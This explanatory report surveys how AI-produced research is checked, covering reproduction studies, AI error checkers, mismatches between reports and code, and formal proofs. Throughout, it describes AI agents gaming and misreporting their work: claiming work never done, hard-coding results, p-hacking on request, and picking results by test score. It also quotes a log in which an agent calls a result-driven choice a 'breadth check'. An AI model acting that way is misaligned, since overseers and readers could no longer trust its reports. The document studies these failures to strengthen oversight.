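Having people rerun analyses is expensive. Reproducing a study from a top economics journal costs about $365 on average, by one estimate, and the American Economic Association spends roughly $750 per article on its data editor's checks. At $365 each, reproducing the 4,452 economics packages would cost about $1.6 million. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, cite these figures as a reason to find out whether AI could take over some of the work.

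In one experiment, 288 researchers were randomly assigned to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT however they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead. Members of the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves, so they passed everything to ChatGPT and followed its guidance. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose up to two further tests of the findings.

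| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-led teams did much worse at reproduction than the human-only and AI-assisted teams, which didn't differ meaningfully from each other. But the human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as the AI-assisted teams. In focus groups held the following year, participants from AI-assisted teams said they gave the AI small tasks, such as finding files and writing routine code, and kept control of the overall analysis. They thought that catching subtle errors still needed human expertise. The experiment can't show exactly why the AI-assisted teams missed more major errors.

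The organisers had deliberately included studies with known coding errors, including badly merged datasets and code that didn't match the article. They had also reproduced all the selected results beforehand, with only small adjustments such as changing file paths. So a study's results could be reproduced even if its code contained a major error. The teams had the code and hours to examine it, but on average they missed about 85% of the known errors. AI-led teams missed the most, roughly 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, which also missed most of them.

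The 37% is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window that could run Python, while the studies' code was in R or Stata, another statistics program. Participants on AI-led teams complained of made-up reasoning, long debugging loops and material too long for the model to take in at once. Current agents can work directly with files and run programs in other languages, which removes some of these problems. The organisers also used only twelve studies, not chosen at random, and trusted members of AI-led teams not to look at the files.

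Agents did far better at a similar task in 2026. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built an AI-assisted workflow that finds a study's materials, recreates the software environment, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. In an early test on 92 studies, it succeeded from start to finish in 87% of cases. The failures came from incomplete replication materials, which had also been the main obstacle for many of the human teams. The task was narrower than in the 2024 experiment, because the workflow targeted at most three results per paper, all from one statistical method. For 67 of the studies, researchers had already verified by hand that at least one such result could be reproduced.

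AI checkers have also quickly become better at finding errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many errors they detect in policy evaluation papers, which estimate the effects of government policies. Early reasoning models caught around 30%. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models caught about five in six, and in July one model, Codex 5.6 Sol, reached 99%. The 99% comes from the part of the benchmark with a single error per paper, and it doesn't count false alarms, which the researchers measured separately with an older model. It also can't be compared directly with the roughly 15% that the teams found in the 2024 experiment, because the benchmark uses different papers and a different list of errors. Still, an overseer who wants an AI system to look for errors now has little reason to rely on results from GPT-4.

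### Rebuilding results without the code

An agent can also try to re-derive a paper's results independently, which is more demanding than a rerun. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents a description of each paper's methods and the original data, but not the code or the results. The agents had to write their own analysis, and the researchers compared its output with the published tables cell by cell. Miske and colleagues' analysts had the same job when they received data without code.

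The test used 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had already classified as fully reproducible. Because the original code was known to produce the published numbers, a different result from the agent pointed to a mistake by the agent, a gap in the paper's description or, for some papers, incomplete data. The original packages averaged 5,599 lines of code, far more detail than a methods section can hold, so the agents had to fill in many steps themselves. Kohler and colleagues still describe the agents as quite successful overall.

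If a second program, written only from the description, produces the same table, then the description is probably accurate and the original code probably does what its authors say. An overseer can't learn this by rerunning the original code. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the description may have left out a step.

The match is also weaker evidence if the agent had already seen the results. Language models are trained on large amounts of published text, and an agent that has memorized a table could adjust its analysis until the numbers agree. Kohler and colleagues examined this risk with ten further papers from the *Economic Journal*, five of which came out after August 2025, the knowledge cutoff of the models they used. Publication dates are an imperfect safeguard because economics drafts often circulate for years before publication. The risk is smaller when an overseer checks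 new, unpublished work, as long as the agent rebuilding the analysis can't see the reported results.

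## Why matching numbers can rest on the wrong method

Unlike a rebuild from the written description, a rerun uses only the code, so it can easily miss a difference between the two. Suppose a report claims that patients' average symptom score, adjusted for age, is 4.6, and the artifact contains this simplified program:

```
function adjust_for_age(scores, ages):
    ...                        # the adjustment described in the report
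    return adjusted_scores

scores, ages = load("patients.csv")
adjust = false

if adjust:
    scores = adjust_for_age(scores, ages)

print(mean(scores))            # prints 4.6
```

Every rerun prints 4.6, but that is the mean of the unadjusted scores. Nobody has computed the adjusted mean. An overseer who searches the code for the adjustment will find a function that does what the report describes, but will have to trace the whole program to notice that it never calls the function. This could happen innocently if an AI system switched the adjustment off while looking for a bug, then wrote the report as if it were still on.

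### What can differ between a claim and its code

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) list seven kinds of mismatch that an auditor can find by reading code. They looked for these mismatches in 96 repositories (folders of code and results) that AI agents had produced along with research reports.

| Mismatch | What the auditor finds | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Different method | The code runs, but its main steps differ from the description | 10 |
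| Leakage | Test data or its answers influence training, tuning or the choice of random seed | 7 |
| False settings | The code lacks the reported settings or fixes them at arbitrary values | 4 |
| Missing method | The code doesn't contain a method that the report describes | 4 |
| Unused module | The code defines a module but skips it or never calls it | 1 |
| Hard-coded result | Someone typed the reported number into the code | 1 |
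| False dataset | The code uses made-up data, or a small part of the dataset named in the report | 0 |

They also found six other kinds of problems, such as undocumented settings and exposed login credentials. A rerun is good at catching an eighth kind of mismatch, which appears only when the code runs and either fails or gives results far below the reported ones.

A hard-coded result is the crudest mismatch. If a program sets `accuracy = 0.94` and prints the value, a rerun will give the same number. An overseer can often expose this by scrambling the input data, because a real calculation should then give a different answer. Software can also detect some empty modules. *Beyond Execution* (2026) describes a checker that parses a program's structure and detects when a dummy has replaced part of a neural network. It might not detect that a program skips a complete function, as in the age example.

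Leakage is harder to spot because the program really does compute the number. Developers test a machine learning model on examples it hasn't seen, to estimate how well it will do on new cases. Suppose 30% of the test examples are also in the training data, and the model has memorized their answers. If it gets 70% of the other test examples right, its score is

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%

Every rerun gives 79%, but the model will probably be right about 70% of the time on new cases.

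The method can also differ from its description in a small but important way. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, give an example from a neural network. The paper describes a step that multiplies a layer's values *f* by a learned quantity σ and then adds another, μ:

*f* → σ × *f* + μ

The code first passes both σ and μ through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The code can therefore only shrink the values and shift them up, while the formula in the paper can also enlarge them, reverse their sign or shift them down. A rerun would reproduce the restricted version's performance, but a reader who built the layer from the paper would build a different one.

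Some claims have no code behind them. The *Audit Summary* from Agents4Science, a Stanford-hosted conference for AI-written papers, describes a study that sorted participants' written explanations into themes. The paper reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Cohen's kappa measures how well two people's labels agree after allowing for chance. The notebook contained neither the sorting nor the kappa calculation, so it could run without errors and still leave the 0.85 untested.

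In other cases the number is real but comes from a different experiment. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers following up on work by scientists, mostly at US national laboratories. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

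To find out where such numbers came from, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. If a paper reports 0.87 for one model and the code produced 0.87 for another, a rerun will produce 0.87 again. Searching the output for the reported value doesn't help much either, since in this sample it would have accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

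Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also tests whether the words around a number identify the right result. Human labellers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable. A pass from a checker like this is good evidence that the number comes from the right place, and a person should check any claim that doesn't pass.

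### How ReAgent combines reading and running

Shen and colleagues built a system called ReAgent that reads a repository before running it. It first turns each claim in the report into a structured record of the method, dataset, settings, metric and result. It then reads the repository's instructions, configuration files and launch scripts, followed by the code that seems relevant to the claims. It links each claim to the code that should support it and checks for mismatches. If checking a claim requires running the code, it records what to run, what output to expect and what evidence to keep.

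Two AI agents then test those claims. One plans the test, and the other installs the software, fetches the data and runs the experiment. The second agent may correct file paths and similar compatibility problems, but it may not change the method, because otherwise it could get the code to run by changing what it computes. ReAgent saves the commands, logs and outputs with the claim they concern, and the planning agent decides whether to try again. Each tested claim ends up as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

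"Blocked" covers tests that couldn't be completed. For one repository, the reported PSNR, a measure of image quality, was 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last stage of the experiment. An overseer who compared the two numbers without finding the bad file might have decided that the reported score was false.

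Simplifying the test during a rerun can lead to the same mistake. In another repository, the reported improvement was a rise in a detection score from 99.31 to 99.42. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used a simplified test to save computing time and concluded that it couldn't verify the improvement. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42.

Shen and colleagues took their test cases from AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on published machine learning models. They set aside 92 of its 188 released repositories as unverifiable because 79 lacked a dataset or trained model, ten had no source code and three had no report. The results describe only the other 96, which may differ from the excluded ones. An overseer who had to decide on all 188 would have been unable to audit nearly half of them.

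To establish the right answers, three Claude models searched the 96 repositories for possible mismatches, and three of the researchers checked everything the models found. These researchers also inspected the repositories where the models found nothing and the records of each rerun.

Reruns reproduced the reported metrics in 33 of the 96 repositories, but only 25 of those also matched their descriptions. The other eight would have passed an audit that relied on reruns alone. ReAgent caught seven of them by inspecting the code.

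Shen and colleagues found mismatches between the code and the described method in 28 repositories: eight of the 33 whose results reproduced (24%) and 20 of the 63 whose results didn't (32%). With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance. An overseer who knew that the numbers matched would have had little more reason to believe that the code did what the report described.

One of the mismatches concerned a method for estimating how much a treatment helps each individual. The report said the error on a standard dataset had fallen from 0.1829 to 0.1539, partly because of an added propensity feature, an estimate of how likely each person was to receive the treatment. The code instead used an S-learner, which trains a single model on people's characteristics and whether they were treated, then compares the model's predictions for each person with and without treatment. Even if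 0.1539 is correct, it isn't evidence that the propensity feature helps. Someone who relied on the report might spend weeks adding that feature to another system.

ReAgent itself made many mistakes. It got both verdicts, on the code and on the rerun, right for 68 of the 96 repositories (70.83%), while Codex, using the same underlying model and materials, did so for 34 (35.42%). The published percentages imply that ReAgent's code inspection found 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 consistent ones, so about two in five of its flags were false alarms. A checker adapted from the work of Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found all 28, but it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories.

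Like a rerun, ReAgent can't check whether a study is well designed. All the repositories came from one AI system, so the rate of mismatches may be quite different for other systems.

### An audit of conference papers

Papers from leading conferences have similar problems. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Their system, AuditOwl, uses an AI agent to compare each paper's claims with its code, then tries to refute each finding in a second pass. For about half of the findings, the agent wrote a small program to check the point.

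AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies in them, a median of seven per paper. It rated 388 as high or medium severity. Most concerned incomplete code or differences between the paper and the code, though it also found bugs and serious problems with methods. It found the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8% of the papers. Some of the missing code may exist where the agent didn't look, but an overseer could rarely have rerun a whole paper.

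Eleven machine learning researchers judged 120 of AuditOwl's findings, from 30 papers. They considered 1.7% incorrect, and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial. These rates aren't directly comparable with ReAgent's two in five, because the researchers judged whether individual findings were true, whereas ReAgent had to decide whether a whole repository contained a mismatch, and one false finding was enough to make that decision wrong. The check also didn't measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed.

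### Whether the checkers can be trusted

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott needed an automated checker because their project had used AI to write 1,000 policy evaluation papers between January and April 2026, too many to review by hand. To find out which checkers were reliable, they wrote a codebook of research errors called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and built a benchmark of papers with planted errors. This is the benchmark on which the best models' scores rose from about 30% to 99%. They also report that the cheapest way to find half of the errors cost about one-ninetieth of what it had a year earlier.

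The 99% is a measure of recall, which is different from precision:

recall = real errors flagged ÷ all real errors

precision = real errors flagged ÷ everything flagged

Suppose 100 papers in a batch of 1,000 contain a serious error. A checker with 99% recall flags 99 of them. If it also flags one in ten of the 900 sound papers, it raises 90 false alarms, and its precision is 99 ÷ 189, or about 52%. An overseer who rejected every flagged paper would reject almost as many good papers as bad ones.

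According to a passage from *The Economist* that Cowen quotes, an AI verifier found errors in all of the 1,000 AI-written papers and at least one severe error in 842 of them. How many of the 842 really contain a severe error depends on the verifier's precision. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an expert's help, but only for the older Codex 5.5.

Researchers plant errors because recall is hard to measure on natural ones. Someone has to find them all first, and there may be very few. In one test in *ReproBridge* (2026), people checked 409 outcomes and found only six invalid ones. Codex flagged six outcomes and was right about five, which gives 83.3% for both recall and precision. If it had missed one more, its recall would have dropped to 67%.

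But recall on planted errors depends on who plants them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first version was too easy to show differences between the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system then found 71 of them. It made 512 comments in all, and nobody checked how many of the others were right. Some probably were, because the original papers had faults of their own.

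Real errors seem to be harder to find than planted ones. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested AI models on 92 real discrepancies between papers and code, collected from user complaints and published reproduction attempts, and on 543 planted ones. The best recall was 46.7% on the real discrepancies and 70.0% on the planted ones. GPT-5 scored the 70.0%, but it had also written the planted discrepancies, which may have helped. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the other, so planted errors are useful for choosing between checkers even if they exaggerate how much a checker will find. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also reports lower scores on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. Human raters thought about a third of the planted contradictions didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding text, which could have made them easier to notice.

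These models are older than today's best, but the gap between precision and recall remains. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined 20 papers more closely, 88% of the discrepancies GPT-5 reported were real, but it found only about half of the known ones. The list of known discrepancies combined those already collected with the models' own confirmed findings. It left out any that nobody had found, so the true recall was probably lower.

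A benchmark also can't test for kinds of error that nobody has thought of, because its designers can include only errors they know how to describe and plant. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that their codebook of error types is complete, and they expect to revise it as they go. A verifier could score 99% on every type in the codebook and still miss errors of a type the codebook leaves out.

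AI checkers are known to be weak at noticing missing information. Every system missed seven of the 100 errors Litvak introduced, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all of their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about that, but none of the systems flagged it. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also found that models did worst on important steps that appear in the code but not in the paper. Code always contains many details that a paper can reasonably leave out, so a checker has to work out which omissions matter.

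Finding some problem in a paper is also easier than finding a particular one. *ReproRepo* (2026) tested AI agents on 7,553 problems that users had reported with the code for 1,149 machine learning papers. Without running anything, the best agent raised at least one related issue for about 90% of the papers, but the agents struggled to locate the problem exactly. An overseer could use the issues an agent raises to decide which papers need attention, but not to approve the rest.

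Verdicts can also depend on the checker. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge grade 30 of the submissions from *Into the Unknown*, and it passed twice as many as the official judge did. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the most papers passing the integrity check. The second judge came from a different developer and ranked the developers' agents in the same order, which makes simple favouritism less likely but doesn't show which judge had the right standard.

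Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that verifiers' recall falls when a paper contains several errors. This is a serious limitation for AI-written research, since their own verifier found errors in all 1,000 papers. They also couldn't use the verifiers' confidence scores to decide which papers a person could safely skip. An overseer can roughly estimate a checker's recall in their own field by planting several errors in each of a few well-understood papers, and its precision by asking an expert to judge a random sample of its flags. The expert can also read a few papers that the checker passed, because errors of an unexpected kind will be among those.

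## Choices made before the final analysis

Even when the code does exactly what the report describes, it records only the analysis that the AI system kept. Suppose a new drug has no effect on anything, and an AI system tests it on 20 outcomes, such as pain, sleep and blood pressure. At the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

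1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The system runs 20 tests, finds that patients on the drug slept better (p = 0.03), deletes the other 19 tests and hands over a short script that compares sleep. Every rerun gives p = 0.03. An overseer who knew about all 20 tests would expect about one result like this by chance, but the script contains no record of the other 19.

Outcomes measured in the same patients are often related, which usually makes the true figure lower than 64%. But an analyst can also choose which patients to exclude and which variables to adjust for, and each choice multiplies the number of possible analyses. Deliberately searching them for a significant result is called p-hacking. The same problem can arise without intent to mislead if the analyst looks at the data, notices that sleep seems promising and runs only that test.

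### Many teams, one dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning nearly three times the odds, with a median of 1.31.

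The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables. Silberzahn and colleagues found that the spread in results was not readily explained by the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise, or other analysts' ratings of their work. If only one of these teams had published, rerunning its code could have reproduced its answer perfectly, whichever answer that was.

Brain imaging involves even more choices. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine hypotheses about which brain regions were active during a decision task. No two teams processed the data the same way. Depending on the hypothesis, from about 6% to 84% of teams answered yes, according to *The Failure of Blobology*, an article that discusses the study. For five of the nine hypotheses, between 22% and 37% of teams answered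 yes.

Teams don't always disagree this much. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) collected 38 analyses of brain activity measured with near-infrared light, and at least 80% of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the group. An overseer who has only one analysis can't tell whether most experts would agree on the answer.

### What AI analysts do with the same freedom

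AI agents make it easy to repeat such studies. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, including the red card data. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and passed 67% of them. The runs that passed still gave different results, and on a question about television news and political views, even the direction of the effect varied.

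The researchers also varied the instructions. When they told the AI to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis, the share of runs that supported it was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, than when they told the AI to be sceptical. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs told to look for support, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers only described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, the difference was modest.

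Two other projects used data from *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), in which Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked human teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In their 89 conclusions, the teams rejected the hypothesis 54 times, supported it 23 times and called it untestable with the data 12 times.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told some agents that they held pro-immigration views and others that they held anti-immigration views. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between the estimates of human researchers with opposing views.

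In the logs, the two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, then diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. The gap widened again when the agents chose which model to report. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40.

Newer models may be harder to steer in this way. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got results similar to those of Miao and colleagues. When they used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent assigned a pro- or anti-immigration view reported a significant result that favoured that view.

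But the newer models do search for significance when the request encourages it. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice, and gave the programme no effect on any of them. They asked GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding". If the 18 measurements were independent, testing all of them would give at least one false positive about 60% of the time. The agent could also restrict the sample or change the statistical model, and it reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. Among the four agents tested on data with no real effects, this rate ranged from 54%, for Claude Opus 5.5, to 98%.

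The statistical tests in the agents' scripts were sound. Gunsilius and colleagues took scripts that agents had written for a version of the trial with a real effect and ran them on new data without one. Between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, about as many as expected at the 5% significance level. The false positives came from choosing an analysis and testing it on the same data, so rerunning the analysis on that data would reproduce them.

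An overseer also cannot rely on an agent's own description of its choices. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration data and asked for the most compelling finding, it tried six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, it had described going through the other outcomes as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

An agent can also make the choice after it has computed the estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents 20 times each on the immigration question. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in two runs when given a neutral request, and in 18 when told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be due to chance. Codex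 barely changed, going from three supporting runs to five. Rerunning Claude Code's scripts would have confirmed the estimates but not shown why its verdict had changed.

In practice, the pressure to find a significant result often comes from users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. One user told it that the results would be significant without a certain date and asked for valid reasons to exclude that date. The team behind the agent now audits completed sessions for such requests and recommendations.

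### Four pitfalls in AI scientist systems

AI systems that develop machine learning methods can select results even when they test no hypotheses, by trying several methods and reporting the one with the best score. Luo and colleagues tested for this and three other pitfalls in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, using their task of sorting strings of coloured shapes.

In a test of whether AI systems choose benchmarks for convenience, each system received 20 versions of the task, along with the best previous score on each, and had to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the previous scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't.

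The test with flipped labels was meant to detect data leakage, but neither system had peeked at the test data. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that either system chose accuracy measures to make its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.

The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both failed the test for selecting results after the fact. Each system runs several experiments and chooses one to take forward. Luo and colleagues gave them sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A sound system would have made the same choices as before, because picking a method by its test score makes the result look better than it is, just as picking the smallest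 of 20 p-values does. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the experiment with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

Luo and colleagues tested an AI auditor with and without code and logs. For each pitfall, the auditor judged 200 projects, half of which contained it. The researchers had planted some of the faults.

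| Pitfall | Cases found, paper alone | Cases found, with code and logs | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With code and logs, the auditor found more than twice the share of after-the-fact selection, but it still missed a third of the cases. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. A newer model would probably make better use of the logs, but no model can reliably recover failed attempts from a paper that leaves them out.

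### Records of every attempt

An overseer who has the execution trace can count the tests. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025 and the sleep result no longer passes. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents often apply such corrections themselves, but that the corrections don't solve the problem because the agents also choose which tests to count after seeing the data.

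A complete trace of one run does not show whether there were other runs. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone could run ten of them for under $17 and hand over only the most convenient result, with a full and accurate trace. To rule this out, the overseer needs a record of every run on the data, which is easiest to get by controlling access to the data.

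Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require a list of the agent's attempts. They rerun the original script on many random subsamples of the data and sort the subsamples by whether its p-value is at or below the reported one, *p*, or above it. They then replay the agent on subsamples from both groups and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so in a share *a*₁ of the favourable subsamples and *a*₀ of the others, then

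corrected *p* = *p* × *a*₁ / (*p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀)

If the two shares are equal, the p-value stays the same. In the immigration example, the agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, so the correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which was still significant. In the simulated trial, the correction cut the false positive rate from 98% to about 5%.

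The correction also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme did have an effect, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the corrected test detected it about 50% of the time. The method takes hundreds of agent runs and doesn't account for a person changing the request after seeing the results.

### Plans registered in advance

A plan written before anyone sees the data can prevent the problem. If it specifies sleep as the only outcome and how to analyse it, the chance of a false positive is 5% again. But most of the preregistered psychology articles that Brodeur and colleagues examined departed from their plans, so the overseer has to compare the plan with the trace.

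AI agents also go beyond their plans. In Alizadeh and colleagues' neutral runs, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 statistical models each, but it fitted 53 on average. Only 11 of the 20 plans stated what would count as support for the hypothesis, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. Without such a rule, an agent that has listed its models can still decide how to interpret them after seeing the results. When told to look for support, Claude Code included a rule in only eight of 20 plans, and it found support in at least ten of the 12 runs without one.

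An agent that already has the data can look at it before writing the plan, so the overseer should ask for the plan before releasing the data. But Gunsilius and colleagues point out that specifying everything in advance gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. A plan can also commit an analyst to a poor method, such as comparing hospital stays without adjusting for how ill the patients were.

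### Running every defensible analysis

Another remedy is to run all the reasonable analyses and report the full range of results, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. Seven decisions with three options each already give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Miao and colleagues instead pooled the models their agents had tried on the immigration question and kept the 4,392 that passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Models using the stock of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those using the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones.

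The same approach can show that a choice has little effect on the result. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one of the red card teams and let them make the choices it left open. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own.

Miao and colleagues also propose an "m-value" to measure how unusual a single result is compared with the pool. It is twice the share of analyses in the pool with results at least as extreme in the same direction, so lower values mean more unusual results. Of the human teams' analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the pool.

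The m-value depends on what is in the pool, so adding agents with more extreme views can make an extreme result look ordinary. It also doesn't measure selection. GPT-6-Luna's immigration result had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, even though the replays showed that the agent favoured that analysis when it looked significant.

A fixed list of choices is likely to be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses fell outside the list used to classify them, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion.

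*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that multiverse analysis also assumes every analysis in the pool is correct. If the stock of immigrants is the wrong measure for the question, the models that use it are wrong, however many there are. The 71% depends on which models the agents happened to try, so it is not the probability that immigration reduces support for social policy. To choose between stock and flow, an overseer has to decide whether the question is about living in a country with many immigrants or about seeing many new ones arrive.

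## Proofs and certificates that a machine can check

A valid proof establishes its theorem no matter how many failed attempts came before it. An overseer therefore doesn't need a record of an AI system's failures, only a way to tell whether the final proof is valid. Data analysis is different, because a system that tries many analyses and keeps one can end up with a false finding.

### How a proof assistant works

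A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a proof, written in the software's own language, against the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the one mathematicians use most. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can build on.

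Suppose an overseer asks an AI system to prove that for every prime number there is a larger prime. The system returns two lines of Lean:

```
theorem larger_prime : ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → ∃ q : ℕ, q > p :=
  fun p _ => ⟨p + 1, Nat.lt_add_one p⟩
```

The part between the theorem's name and `:=` is the statement. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exists" and ℕ stands for the natural numbers. The proof, on the second line, takes any prime *p*, uses *p* + 1 as the number *q*, and applies `Nat.lt_add_one`, a library theorem that every natural number is less than the next one.

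Lean passes the proof to its kernel, a small program that checks each inference. Here the kernel checks that *p* + 1 is a natural number, and that the cited theorem, applied to *p*, gives exactly what the statement requires. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. In longer proofs, authors usually write commands called tactics, which search for the steps automatically, but the kernel still checks the steps they find. The overseer therefore doesn't have to trust the tactics or the AI system. Ding and colleagues rank formal verifiers of this kind in the top tier of ways to check an AI agent's work.

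Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to check their own results in Lean. An overseer can now reasonably ask for a formal proof along with a new theorem.

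### What the overseer still has to read or trust

The kernel accepts the two lines above, but they don't prove what the overseer asked for. The statement doesn't require *q* to be prime, so it means only that for every prime there is a larger number. It should end with `∃ q : ℕ, q.Prime ∧ q > p`, where ∧ means "and". Choosing *p* + 1 for *q* then fails, because 3 + 1 = 4 isn't prime. A proof needs an idea that goes back to Euclid, which is to choose any prime factor of (1 × 2 × ⋯ × *p*) + 1. Dividing this number by any number from 2 to *p* leaves a remainder of 1, so the prime factor must be larger than *p*.

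A definition can hide the same gap. If the AI system writes its own definition, `def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := n > 1`, and uses `IsPrime` in the statement, the statement will look right, but *p* + 1 will again be enough to prove it. The overseer therefore has to read the definitions as well as the statement.

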